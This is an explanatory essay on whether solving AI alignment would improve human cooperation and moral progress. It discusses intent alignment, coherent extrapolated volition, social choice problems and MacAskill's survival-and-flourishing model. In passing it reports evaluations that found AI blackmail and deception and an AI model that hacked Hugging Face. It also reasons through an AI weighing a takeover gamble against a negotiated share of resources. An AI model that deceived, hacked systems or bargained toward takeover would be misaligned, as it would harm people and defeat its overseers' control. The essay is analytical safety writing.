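# Would solving technical AI alignment improve human cooperation and moral progress?

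## What would count as solving alignment, and as gains in cooperation and morality?

AI alignment is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. Much of it grew out of worry about two kinds of system more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and superintelligence would be far more capable than any person or organisation at nearly all such work. If a system like that pursued its own goals, its makers might be unable to stop it. Many discussions therefore treat alignment as the main obstacle to a good future, which makes it easy to hope that solving it will also lead people to cooperate and behave better.

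Whether that hope is reasonable depends a good deal on what "alignment", "cooperation" and "moral progress" mean, and people use all three terms loosely. Defining them clearly settles some of the disagreement, but not all of it.

### What "aligned" means

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the narrowest definition in wide use in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018). He wrote that an AI system is aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he called this property intent alignment. The person or organisation the system acts for is called its principal.

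Christiano compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what the boss wants. Such an assistant can still misunderstand an instruction or miss a bad side effect. An assistant who mistakenly buys apples for a boss who prefers oranges is still aligned, because "aligned" describes the assistant's motives, not knowledge or skill. Christiano treats moral errors the same way, separating the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing from the problem of working out which thing is right. Only the first is part of alignment as he defines it. He concedes that the definition is very imprecise, since nobody has a settled account of what it means for a machine to "try" or what a person "wants".

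If engineers could reliably build intent-aligned systems, they would have solved technical alignment in this sense. The definition doesn't restrict who the principal is, so it could be a children's hospital or a secret police force.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes on AI risk, argues in *"Aligned" shouldn't be a synonym for "good"* that perfect alignment means only that AI systems won't want to deliberately disregard their designers' intent. In her example, which a commenter quotes in the LessWrong discussion of *New blog: Planned Obsolescence*, Google could use perfect alignment techniques to train very capable models that were fully motivated to raise advertising revenue, and equally motivated to sell customers' private information or censor videos critical of Xi Jinping if Google asked. She lists many problems that alignment leaves open, including misuse, inequality, high-stakes errors, the chain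 of command over AI systems, security, global stability, how to combine many people's preferences, and unsolved problems in philosophy and metaethics. On inequality, *Alignment is not all you need* argues that an economy that depends on AI might develop poor institutions, as countries that depend on natural resources tend to, because a state that no longer needs its people's work has less reason to keep paying them an income.

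The same commenter objects that the gap between "aligned" and "good" is narrower than Cotra suggests. A very powerful system told to raise advertising revenue must not cover the planet with servers whose bots click on advertisements, or manipulate the board into approving its plans. To avoid all such actions, it needs a subtle grasp of what people find acceptable, and the commenter thinks a system with that grasp is most of the way to benevolence. Another participant answers that ordinary people understand goodness well enough to do science without causing catastrophes, but that doesn't make them benevolent sovereigns. This answer seems right as far as it goes. Intent alignment does exclude disasters that no principal wants, and a powerful system does need moral understanding to foresee them. But a system could understand what people would object to without being motivated to respect those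 objections, as a confidence trickster does, and Christiano's definition concerns only motive. An intent-aligned system could therefore still cause any harm that its principal is content to see done.

### Other things a system could align with

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, compares intentions with five other candidates for what AI should be aligned with, and each can be read as fixing a problem with the one before. A system that follows *instructions* to the letter would give King Midas what he asked for rather than what he wanted. Gabriel's modern example is an agent trained to maximise its score in the computer game CoastRunners, which looped in circles collecting points and never finished the race. A system that follows *expressed intentions* avoids this literalism. But intentions can be misinformed or cruel, and a system working at superhuman speed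 will meet situations for which its principal has formed no intention.

*Revealed preferences*, meaning what people's behaviour shows them to prefer, are a broader target, but they are hard to infer. Many reward functions (numerical rules for what counts as success) fit the same behaviour, so an observer has to choose among them using contestable assumptions about how rational people are. Everyday behaviour also gives little evidence about what people would prefer in an emergency. People also prefer some things that harm them, some want others to fail, and those who have had a hard life may have learnt to want very little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, but notes that developers still rely heavily on what users' choices and clicks suggest they want.

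The next option is *informed preferences*, where the system does what its principal would want if rational and informed. Gabriel objects, following David Hume, that someone with full information and good reasoning about means could still have any end, including hurting someone. A system could instead serve a person's *interests*, meaning what is objectively best for that person. This would rule out helping people harm themselves, but stealing may be in someone's interest and still be wrong. The last option is *values*, where the system does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. Gabriel favours alignment with moral principles, since principles can combine a person's directions with limits on what anyone may do to others. To settle whose principles to use, he would look for a fair way of choosing them among people who disagree, rather than try to discover the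 true moral theory and encode it.

Some writers on the long-term future use a coarser division into task preferences, human values and idealised values. Aligning a system with task preferences means training it to do tasks the way users like them done. Companies have good commercial reasons to do this, and the training data are easy to get, since a rater can judge whether a poem is good but nobody can rate a thousand attempts at creating a just society. These writers expect task preferences to be the default target.

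An AI system has *alignment to idealised values* if it pursues what people would value if they were fully informed and had reflected. The best-known version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004). This standard is more demanding than Gabriel's informed preferences, because reflection is supposed to improve people's ends as well as their choice of means. Nobody has shown whether reflection would do so, or whether it would lead different people to the same values.

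Gabriel doubts the assumption, which he calls the "simple thesis", that we can solve the technical problem now and choose the values later. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, has the same structure as moral theories on which people should maximise good outcomes. It is less obvious how to make such a system respect a right that must hold even when violating it would raise the total reward. If Gabriel is right, the choice of technique already favours some moralities over others.

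### Cooperation, altruism and moral progress

A cooperation problem is a situation in which everyone could gain by acting together but each has a reason not to. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect, and their payoffs (A's first) are these:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

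If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 when both could have had 3. Promising to cooperate doesn't help, because each would gain by breaking the promise and so neither can rely on the other's. Economists call this a commitment problem.

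A court could make selfish players cooperate by fining every defector more than 2. Defecting would then yield less than 3 against a cooperator and less than 0 against a defector, so cooperating would be better in both cases. The players would also cooperate if they cared enough about each other. Suppose each values the other's payoff at a fraction *w* of their own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is then worth 3 + 3*w* and defecting is worth 5, so cooperating is better once *w* is above two thirds. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5*w* and defecting is worth 1 + *w*, so *w* only has to be above one quarter. Such regard is altruism when it makes people willing to bear a cost for the good of others, including strangers. The fine produces cooperation without altruism, and people can also be altruistic without cooperating, as when an anonymous donor coordinates with nobody.

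Now suppose two AI systems replace the players, each perfectly intent-aligned with a principal who wants the highest payoff. If the game is otherwise the same, both systems defect and their principals get 1 each. The systems could do better only by changing the game, for example by making promises that the other side could verify.

Cooperation can also harm everybody outside it. Suppose the players in the same table are two cement producers. To "cooperate" is to keep to an agreed high price, and to "defect" is to undercut the other firm. A price-fixing cartel that holds together has solved its cooperation problem, and the firms' joint payoff rises from 2 to 6. Customers lose more than the firms gain, because some of them stop buying at the higher price. If the customers' loss is 6 (a figure for illustration only), everyone taken together is worse off by 2. Any technology that makes agreements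 in general easier to keep also makes this one easier to keep.

Gabriel quotes the psychologist Joshua Greene's view that morality is a set of psychological adaptations that let otherwise selfish individuals reap the benefits of cooperation. If morality were only that, more cooperation would almost by definition be moral progress. The view may well be right about where morality came from, but it doesn't provide a standard for judging the cement cartel, whose members cooperate successfully.

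Moral progress here means lasting improvement in moral beliefs, motives, conduct or institutions, judged by a stated standard. Allen Buchanan and Rachell Powell describe several kinds in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). People may comply better with valid moral norms or act from better motives. They may also stop condemning what was never wrong, such as lending at interest, and start condemning what earlier generations accepted, such as rape within marriage. Buchanan and Powell focus mostly on growing inclusiveness, the recognition that people outside one's own group, and to some extent animals, have moral standing too. Peter Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981) attributes a similar expansion to reasoning. It argues that concern for others began with kin and neighbours, and that once people had to justify their conduct in terms others could accept, they struggled to find a good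 reason for excluding other tribes and, later, other species.

Calling a change "progress" requires a standard, and people usually use their own. Some people see the spread of legal abortion as progress, while others see it as a moral disaster. They disagree partly about who belongs in the moral circle, so the standard of widening that circle cannot settle the dispute. Philosophers also disagree about whether there are moral facts for a society to get closer to. The idea of moral progress can still be useful despite these difficulties. The abolition of slavery counts as an improvement under almost any moral view that anyone now defends, and people who make claims about future progress can at least state the standard they are using.

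### Necessary, sufficient, enabling

Take two towns on opposite banks of a river, and a plan to build a bridge. The bridge is a *necessary* condition for trade between them if there can be no trade without it, which is false if boats can cross. It is a *sufficient* condition if trade is certain to follow once the bridge stands, which is false if the townspeople hate each other or make the same goods. Most likely it is an *enabling* condition: it makes trade possible, or more likely, without guaranteeing it. (Statisticians have formal measures of how necessary or sufficient a cause is.)

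If solving alignment means intent alignment, it is not sufficient for better cooperation or moral progress. The two AI systems in the prisoner's dilemma serve their principals faithfully and both still defect, so their alignment does not improve cooperation. Faithful AI that helped the cement producers maintain their cartel would improve cooperation but hardly morality, and the same AI at Cotra's Google would sell customers' private information on request. Alignment is not literally necessary either, since people abolished the slave trade and agreed to protect the ozone layer without any help from AI. Those who call it necessary must mean something more limited, that once very powerful AI exists, misaligned systems could destroy the conditions under which people cooperate and improve at all. This may be true, but avoiding that catastrophe would not necessarily make the world kinder or more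 cooperative than it was before.

The claim worth debating is that solving technical alignment would enable cooperation and moral progress. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) acknowledges that instructions, intentions and preferences can all be unethical, but holds that learning to align AI with them may be an important step towards aligning it with the values of a whole society. One objection is that people would not go on to take the remaining steps. The standard reply is that AI could solve the remaining problems. *Alignment is not all you need* responds that AI may not be good enough to solve them before it becomes highly capable. How much that matters depends on whether the problems can wait until then.

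The answer changes again if "aligned" means aligned with the moral beliefs a society holds. People would get more of the conduct they already approve of, which is an improvement only where their beliefs are sound. For example, an AI system aligned with prevailing opinion in Britain in 1750 would have helped run the slave trade.

If alignment means alignment to idealised values, the answer to the title question is close to "yes" by definition, because such a system pursues what people would value with full information and after reflection. This assumes that reflection improves people. It is still uncertain whether anyone would build one and whether people who have not yet done that reflecting would put up with it. Two people who agree on every fact can therefore give opposite answers if one has Christiano's assistant in mind and the other has Yudkowsky's extrapolation.

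### Where alignment stood in late 2026

No one had solved alignment in any of these senses by October 2026, although some researchers had grown more hopeful. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, from early 2026, reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough, and that David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency had cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. One reason for optimism is that language models pick up a working knowledge of human values by learning from vast quantities of human writing. Few people expected this when the leading systems learnt by playing games against themselves. Another is that capabilities have grown step by step, so developers can make mistakes and correct them.

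The same article also gives reasons not to relax. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, says that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because the models are not yet truly superhuman. Nobody knows how well current oversight methods will work on systems more capable than their overseers, and researchers trying to elicit bad behaviour have already found blackmail and deception.

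A more serious case followed that summer, when an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face*, a post of 3 August 2026, is about this hack. The hack alone does not show that the model was misaligned in Christiano's sense, because that depends on what the model thought its principal wanted.

Alignment may never be solved, so the question of what solving it would do for cooperation and morality is conditional. Whether it is solved may depend on how well people cooperate. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has written that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7%, given heavy investment in safety and the political will for international coordination.

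## Would an aligned superintelligence be enough by itself?

Some people think that little else would need doing if researchers solved alignment and somebody used the solution to build a superintelligence. An essay that Microsoft AI published in 2025 presents AI as the way society "escapes an increasingly zero-sum world", one where a person can gain only at another's expense. This is a hope about cooperation as well as wealth. A more careful version of the view comes from people who worried about superintelligence early and concluded that almost everything depends on what it tries to do. They think a superintelligence that tries to do the right thing can work out the rest, including how people should live together.

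### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes in detail what "the right thing" might be. It begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A respects his decision but not his *volition*, which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky wants a superintelligence to act on the volition of all humanity.

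A person's volition is harder to work out the further a question is from anything they have considered. Suppose Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, is asked what code a safe AI should run. He would need years of education to answer, and by then he might reject much of what he now believes. But he already has some relevant wishes, since he would not want anyone to build a machine that turns the solar system into paperclips.

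The AI would model each person's mind and predict what that person would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". With more knowledge, Fred would choose box B instead of box A. With faster thinking, someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would find the simpler way that would otherwise take another week's thought. The last condition covers desires that conflict with a person's ideals. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others. The AI looks into his mind and finds that he simply hates Steve, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that with less hatred he would be horrified by his own plan. Killing Steve is therefore not part of Fred's volition. The AI would also model people growing up together, because someone who reflected alone in a padded cell would turn out differently.

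The AI would then have billions of predicted volitions, and it would act only where enough of them agree. Yudkowsky thought a strong, settled preference among 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one among 60%, so he did not mean a majority vote. He also described three features that make a volition a poorer guide. *Spread* is unpredictability. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana but complain if nobody offered one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now. All three should weaken the case for steering people towards something more than the case for preventing something. For example, if our distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't follow, the AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop us from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If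 the predictions were too chaotic, the AI should shut down rather than guess.

Yudkowsky changed his mind about part of this within two days of writing it. He came to see the procedure as an *initial dynamic*, a way of asking humanity what it wants. The answer might be a different AI, a constitution or no AI at all. The programmers would then need only a starting point good enough for humanity's volition to correct, and even the rules for weighing agreement would be provisional. He wanted to leave room for moral progress. Slavery once seemed normal to many people, and something that seems normal today may later look as bad. Programmers who gave an AI a fixed list of principles would make their own errors permanent. Yudkowsky guessed that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong.

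Yudkowsky also wanted to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the AI. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers, careful enough to build a superintelligence safely, who ask themselves what advice they would give an atheist American Jew doing the same job. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he wouldn't do it. They would do better to tell him not to trust his present opinions, to work out what he would think if he knew more, and to include the whole world. They should then follow that advice themselves. The thought experiment makes it plausible that enemies could accept the same procedure, but only if they already suspect they might be wrong. Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether even such cautious groups would find they had nothing to fight over.

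Under this scheme, the AI acts on its predictions of what wiser people would want. Much of the moral progress therefore occurs only in those predictions, and actual people may be no wiser than before. Yudkowsky hoped that people would catch up and that the arrangement would give them time to do so. He thought the AI should not argue with people or even show them its reasoning, because they ought to work out their own philosophies. So even the proposal that best supports the view that an aligned superintelligence would be enough still leaves people to grow morally on their own.

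Coherent extrapolated volition could also go badly. If only 20% of humanity cares about kindness even after extrapolation, the other 80% could agree on a rule that lets whoever owns computing power do anything with it, including create innocent minds and torture them. Yudkowsky calls this "a real possibility" but declines to rule it out in the initial dynamic, because that would impose the programmers' morality on everyone. As a safeguard, he suggests a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could stop the AI from going ahead. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists, among the proposal's main problems, the great difficulty of building it and the related worry that human values may not converge.

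### Soares's estimates

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which under an earlier name published Yudkowsky's proposal, quantified this outlook in 2022 by estimating how much of the future's potential value people would realise in different scenarios. He calls an outcome a "strong utopia" if it realises at least 95% of that value. He considers strong utopia practically certain if humanity solves every problem involved in aiming a superintelligence at what we would ideally want. If humanity deploys a superintelligence that aims at something else, he gives roughly a 90% chance to a universe largely without conscious experience and 10% to one that is good on balance. Soares calls his figures rough and unstable, and he did not derive them from a model.

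Soares regards intelligence as a universal problem-solver. What the future should look like is a subtle question, and people have fewer than ten slots of working memory, so he expects them to answer it much better with superintelligent help. The AI might set up some guardrails and pass most choices back to people, whose values he wants to see mature. He does not think superintelligence is enough without the right aim, because he expects one built with present methods to destroy nearly everything of value.

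A reader objected that Soares's good scenario is good by definition. Someone replied that most people should accept that solving all those problems gives outcomes about as good as possible, and that any disagreement would mostly come from different uses of words such as "ideally" and "good". That seems correct, but it means that the near-certainty comes from how Soares describes the scenario, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast of what follows an engineering success. The description already assumes that somebody has settled whose ideals count and has chosen to pursue them.

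Another reader asked why people who had such an AI would agree to use it for humanity's combined wishes. One defender answered that resources would be so abundant that selfish wants would soon be met, and predicted that an extrapolation of their own mind would end up taking everyone else's into account. This may be true of that person, but Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, expects most people to use aligned AI mainly for their own consumption.

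### Where the argument changes meaning

People who think alignment is enough often rely on an argument like this:

1. People will build AGI, perhaps within a few decades.
2. AGI will largely determine the long-term future.
3. AGI will be either misaligned, in which case it could cause an existential catastrophe, or aligned, in which case it will optimise the world for human values.
4. Therefore, if people solve alignment, the long-term future will go well.

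The first two premises are open to doubt. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) finds too little reason to think we are close to a superintelligence that could resolve major human problems, and criticises the idea of worsening climate change now in the hope that one will fix it later. This is a good reason not to gamble on early success, but it leaves open what would happen if such a system did arrive. In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Vinding objects that some altruists move too quickly from the second premise to the view that technical safety research is the best response. Even if AI shapes everything, people might do as much good by influencing who controls it.

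The third premise has a more basic problem, because "aligned" means different things in its two halves. If it means aligned with idealised values, the second half is true almost by definition, though pursuing people's values doesn't guarantee achieving them. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, imagines an AI that helps a drug company improve the way two proteins bind, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. Then a new pathogen appears that relies on a similar binding, and the work becomes useful for making weapons, a risk that even an AI with good values couldn't have known about when it helped.

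On this reading, the first half of the premise becomes doubtful. An honest, obedient assistant that writes code and letters counts as misaligned because it isn't pursuing humanity's idealised values, but it needn't cause a catastrophe. Soares's two scenarios barely allow for a superintelligence like this, which does what its owners ask and never takes control.

If "aligned" means intent alignment, the second half doesn't follow. An intent-aligned AGI will optimise for human values only if its principals want what people would value on reflection, or if something makes them act as if they did. Without this premise, the argument shows only that solving alignment removes one route to catastrophe. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes avoiding futures of roughly zero value, such as extinction or a misaligned AI takeover, from improving the futures in which we survive.

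Großmann shows why it doesn't help to reply that any AI that led to a bad future was not really aligned. The example is an AI in the year 2000 that invents the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, at the request of people who wanted exactly that. If language models later did severe harm to society, we would have to say that the AI had been misaligned all along, although it did what its users wanted and nobody could have foreseen the harm. Großmann recommends fixing the target in advance, as courts do when they judge negligence by what someone could have known at the time. An aligned AI could then have bad results, so alignment would no longer be sufficient by definition.

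Even a principal with excellent intentions might not know what to ask for. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer argues that a superintelligence would be hard to instruct sensibly, a problem he treats as separate from whether it would want to follow instructions.

### What developers are paid to build

The missing premise would be easier to believe if somebody had a strong reason to direct AI towards humanity's deeper values. Currently, the financial incentives favour serving task preferences. By 2023 OpenAI had hired hundreds of contractors to help automate basic programming, and there is no comparable market for moral reflection.

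Wild animals are a good test case, because most people don't worry about their suffering now but may decide on reflection that they should. Huge numbers of wild animals starve, fall ill or are eaten alive. A superintelligence might be able to design ecosystems with much less suffering, but few customers would pay for that, and many people believe we should leave nature as it is. AI systems that served those people well would help them preserve it, and might one day help them spread it to other planets.

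Demand also affects problems that nearly everyone wants to solve, such as preventing pandemics. The same advances in biology may help both attackers and defenders, and the result depends partly on whether releasing a deadly disease is easier than protecting a society against one. In politics, an obedient AI will draft equally good papers for stricter and looser regulation. In both cases, alignment gives the better side an advantage only if more people, or people with more resources, use AI for that side.

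There are two good replies to this argument. First, it dates from the time of GPT-4, when it seemed likely that an AI would need expert examples and feedback in each field to do valuable work there. This matters less as AI systems become more general, because a charity could then apply the same system to animal welfare that a bank uses for trading. But the charity still has to exist and be able to pay for enough computing power to make a difference. Second, developers do more than satisfy task preferences. Großmann mentions Constitutional AI, which uses written principles to generate feedback for training, so some moral content already goes into commercial systems. But a principle that stops an AI from helping a poisoner doesn't make the AI search for neglected moral problems.

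### Principals who want different things

Some critics of the sufficiency argument contrast intent alignment with *moral alignment*, which accounts for the goals of everyone the AI affects. For example, an intent-aligned AI would help an operator who wants to hurt animals for fun, while a morally aligned AI would refuse.

Older technologies show the same gap. A child who hits her brother with a foam sword and a president who orders an atomic bombing both have tools that do what they want. The child's moral judgment matters little because the sword can't do much damage, but Truman's mattered a great deal because the two bombs he ordered killed roughly 200,000 people. Less dramatically, social media feeds may serve their owners' wish for profit very well while making users lonelier and more polarised.

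Critics who argue that we shouldn't build a very powerful AI until we have made much more progress in moral philosophy ask too much. They reason that we don't know what goals to give it because, as Hume held, logic alone cannot take us from facts about the world to claims about what we ought to do. But people know enough about morality to reject torture for fun, and they abolished slavery without first agreeing on a moral theory.

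The point about power is more convincing. People with incompatible goals live together partly because elections, courts and rival centres of power stop any of them from getting everything they want. A group with an obedient superintelligence might be able to ignore these checks and impose its moral mistakes on everyone else. Giving such systems to many groups would avoid this danger, but the groups' goals would still conflict, and Großmann argues that many individually aligned systems can do harm through their interactions.

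Yudkowsky's answer is to make humanity as a whole the principal. He says the programmers are ordinary people who deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and he treats handing over the decision as part of their professional ethics. This removes the conflict if the programmers go along. But they would be giving up the chance to rule the world or to hand that power to their employer or government, so the plan requires them to be unusually fair-minded before the AI has helped improve anyone's morals.

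### People who would reject their own better judgement

Even if the people in charge want to follow idealised values, they might refuse once they see what those values are. Many people today accept homosexuality, but someone in medieval Europe would have found that very hard to accept, even if they would have agreed after enough reflection. If an AI had predicted this change and acted on it, its medieval owners would probably have concluded that it was broken.

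Yudkowsky illustrates the difficulty by imagining how Americans of 1800 would react to the America of 2000. Some would be horrified that the federal government had overruled the states on slavery. Most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led there. He is sure that something about a good future would horrify us too, which complicates his proposal for a Last Judge. A judge from 1800 might have switched off a process that was working, but without a judge, nobody could stop a process that looked just as shocking and had actually gone wrong. Yudkowsky suggests choosing someone tolerant and broad-minded, and thinks theory may eventually settle what kind of check is necessary. He does not explain how the judge could tell moral progress from malfunction.

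An AI could instead try to persuade people. But an AI that could argue a medieval bishop out of his beliefs might also be able to argue him into false ones, and he would have trouble telling the difference. Jan Leike proposed a more gradual method in 2023. Researchers would record people deliberating about questions of value, train a language model on the records, and use it to simulate deliberations about new questions, with people still involved. Participants could recognise the results as an extension of their own thinking, which would make them easier to accept. But the method probably also keeps the results closer to what participants already believe, and medieval participants might have deliberated carefully and still condemned homosexuality.

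### No single, fixed target

The argument so far depends on there being something definite that people would want on reflection. Großmann denies that human values supply a single alignment target and says that the target changes over time. He also separates the normative question of what the target should be from the factual questions of what people want and what their actions will lead to. Even a narrow project involves contested choices. When researchers tried to remove gender bias from a language system, they deleted its association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". They had to decide which associations were harmful stereotypes and which were part of a word's meaning.

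Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) similarly argue in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that a universally moral AI is ill-defined, because human morality is plural and depends on context and history. They draw on Alan Fiske's theory that people relate to each other in four basic ways: by sharing as a group, by rank, by keeping things even, and by price. The same act can be right in one kind of relationship and wrong in another. For example, charging for dinner is normal in a restaurant but insulting at a family table. This shows that an AI can't apply one simple rule everywhere, but each setting may still have a right answer, and most people would agree about the dinner.

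Combining different people's values is a harder problem. Großmann cites work that uses impossibility results from social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions, to argue that no single objective can meet every reasonable requirement. The oldest example of this kind of trouble needs only three people. Suppose they have reflected fully, and rank three plans for the world's wild places as follows:

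| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | leave alone | redesign | replace |
| Ben | redesign | replace | leave alone |
| Cleo | replace | leave alone | redesign |

"Redesign" means changing ecosystems so that animals suffer less, and "replace" means covering the land with computers that run happy digital minds. Ana and Cleo prefer leaving nature alone to redesigning it. Ana and Ben prefer redesigning it to replacing it. Ben and Cleo prefer replacing it to leaving it alone. Whichever plan an AI chose, two of the three would prefer the same alternative, and better information wouldn't help because nobody is mistaken about the facts. The AI could try to weigh how strongly each person feels, as Yudkowsky suggests, but then someone has to decide how to compare the strength of different people's wishes. If the AI did nothing because the wishes don't cohere, nature would be left alone,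 which is Ana's first choice.

Real disagreements may be less stubborn than this, and whether reflection tends to bring people together is an open question. AI complicates that question by changing the people whose values it is supposed to follow, which Großmann calls "performative target shift". For example, if years of talking to AI systems made people more willing to let AI decide things, an AI could perfectly satisfy new values that it had helped to create. Extrapolating those values would not solve the problem, because it would start from people AI had already influenced.

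The most promising reply is to stop looking for one set of human values. According to Großmann, Gabriel and Geoff Keeling accepted in 2025 that people have many different values, and proposed aligning AI with principles that result from a fair process. This requires less than agreement on values, because people who disagree about religion or animals can often still agree to respect an election or a court. Großmann finds the proposal more plausible than assuming one correct value system, but objects that it replaces the problem of finding the right values with the problem of defining a fair process.

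In the three-person example, the outcome can depend on the order of voting. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo vote between two plans, then between the winner and the third. If they start with "leave alone" against "redesign", "replace" wins in the end. Starting with "redesign" against "replace" makes "leave alone" the final winner, and starting with "replace" against "leave alone" makes it "redesign". Whoever sets the order can therefore choose the result. Drawing the order at random would be fair to all three, and they might well accept it, but nobody could then claim that the AI was following humanity's true values.

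Großmann's objection is therefore correct but not fatal, since societies do agree on procedures that are fair enough. A fair process can still be unwise. If every adult in medieval Europe had had an equal say, the resulting principles would probably still have condemned homosexuality. Someone also has to decide who takes part, and the wild animals don't get a vote even though they have more at stake than Ana, Ben or Cleo.

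## Is alignment a precondition, or must human cooperation come first?

One can accept that alignment can't guarantee a good future and still think it has to come first, because people can't cooperate or improve morally if a misaligned AI has killed them or taken away all their power. MacAskill's *Better Futures* provides a simple way to see how much follows from this.

### Survival multiplied by flourishing

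MacAskill treats the expected value of the future as the product of two factors. *Surviving* is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, for example through extinction or permanent disempowerment. *Flourishing* is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids that loss, as a share of the best future people could feasibly reach.

Suppose surviving is 0.8 and flourishing is 0.1. MacAskill says figures like these are close to his own views. The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Making survival certain would add 0.02, raising this to 0.10, whereas doubling flourishing would raise it to 0.16. Removing every shortfall in flourishing would add 0.72, or 36 times as much as making survival certain.

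Survival and flourishing each count for nothing if the other is zero. The precondition view is therefore right that flourishing depends on survival, but this doesn't make alignment the most valuable thing to work on. It may still be, because the figure of 36 compares the sizes of the two problems, not how easily people can reduce them. MacAskill thinks the strongest objection to his view is that people may not know how to increase flourishing, and he claims only that the two problems deserve roughly similar priority.

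Solving alignment also wouldn't make survival certain. If misaligned AI accounts for half of the 0.2 risk, and pandemics and wars for the rest, solving alignment raises survival to 0.9 and the value of the future to 0.09. This gain of 0.01 may be an overestimate. MacAskill points out that a world that needs saving is more likely to be uncoordinated and poorly directed. If flourishing in the rescued worlds averages 0.05 instead of 0.1, the gain falls to 0.005.

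The calculation also assumes that surviving futures are good on balance. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI*, worries more about terrible things a surviving civilisation might do. Nearly every past society committed atrocities without recognising them, so it would be suspicious if such atrocities had all ended thirty years ago. Factory farms now keep tens of billions of animals in conditions we would call torture if inflicted on people, and great wealth has not ended the practice. If flourishing were −0.1, making survival certain would lower the value of the future from −0.08 to −0.10. Few people expect the future to be that bad, but anyone who does has no reason to want alignment for survival alone.

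### Doing without alignment

Survival depends on aligning a superintelligence only if somebody builds one. People could decide never to build one. They would still cooperate, quarrel and sometimes improve, as they did before AI, but they would give up whatever a superintelligence could do about disease and poverty. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the worry about authoritarian states seems to concern a pause that China doesn't join. He asks whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. If Amodei would, the obstacle to that pause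 is a failure to cooperate, which better alignment research alone wouldn't remove.

People could also build AI systems whose goals differ from ours and make deals with them. Suppose a system would have a 10% chance of taking over the world if it tried, and would be shut down with nothing if it failed. If it cares only about its expected share of the world's resources, it should prefer a guaranteed 15% to the gamble. People would keep 85% and avoid the risk of a takeover, even though the system would not share their goals.

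A deal with an AI works only if each side can rely on the other. The AI has to believe that people will keep their side once they no longer fear it, and people have to know that the AI isn't hiding a plan that would get it more. The AI will also demand more as it becomes more powerful. An AI with a 90% chance of a successful takeover has no reason to accept less than 90% of everything, and it may not need to keep earlier bargains. Deals could therefore gain time with systems that people can still stop, but they look like a poor permanent substitute for alignment. Companies and governments would also have to make promises that outlast a change of management or an election.

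A more optimistic view is that a superintelligence would become moral without anyone's help. Better reasoning led some people to reject slavery, so a much better reasoner might recognize moral errors that people still make. It might also conclude that cooperation is in its interest. The usual reply is Nick Bostrom's 2012 *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A system whose only goal is to make paperclips could understand every argument against killing people and still use that understanding to make more paperclips.

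The thesis concerns what is possible, so it doesn't show that a superintelligence would probably have bad goals. Some philosophers would also reject it because they think anyone who truly grasps a moral truth must be moved by it. But it isn't enough for the optimist that some superintelligent systems would become moral unaided, because people would still have to find out which ones before building them. A particular weakness of the argument from cooperation is that cooperation is mostly beneficial when each side needs the other, and a system that could copy itself and build its own robots might need people very little.

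### The argument that people must agree first

Never building superintelligence replaces the problem of aligning AI with that of getting people not to build it. *Is AI Alignment Enough?*, an essay from an online AI safety forum, goes further and calls "human alignment" both necessary and sufficient for humanity's goal. The essay borrows a very modest version of that goal from Yudkowsky, which is that any AI doing a hugely important engineering task for us should have less than a 50% chance of killing a billion or more people. The essay adds equally horrible outcomes to this limit. Humanity is "aligned" if it won't build an AI powerful enough to break the limit unless someone can prove beforehand that the AI is safe enough and there is a task worth the risk.

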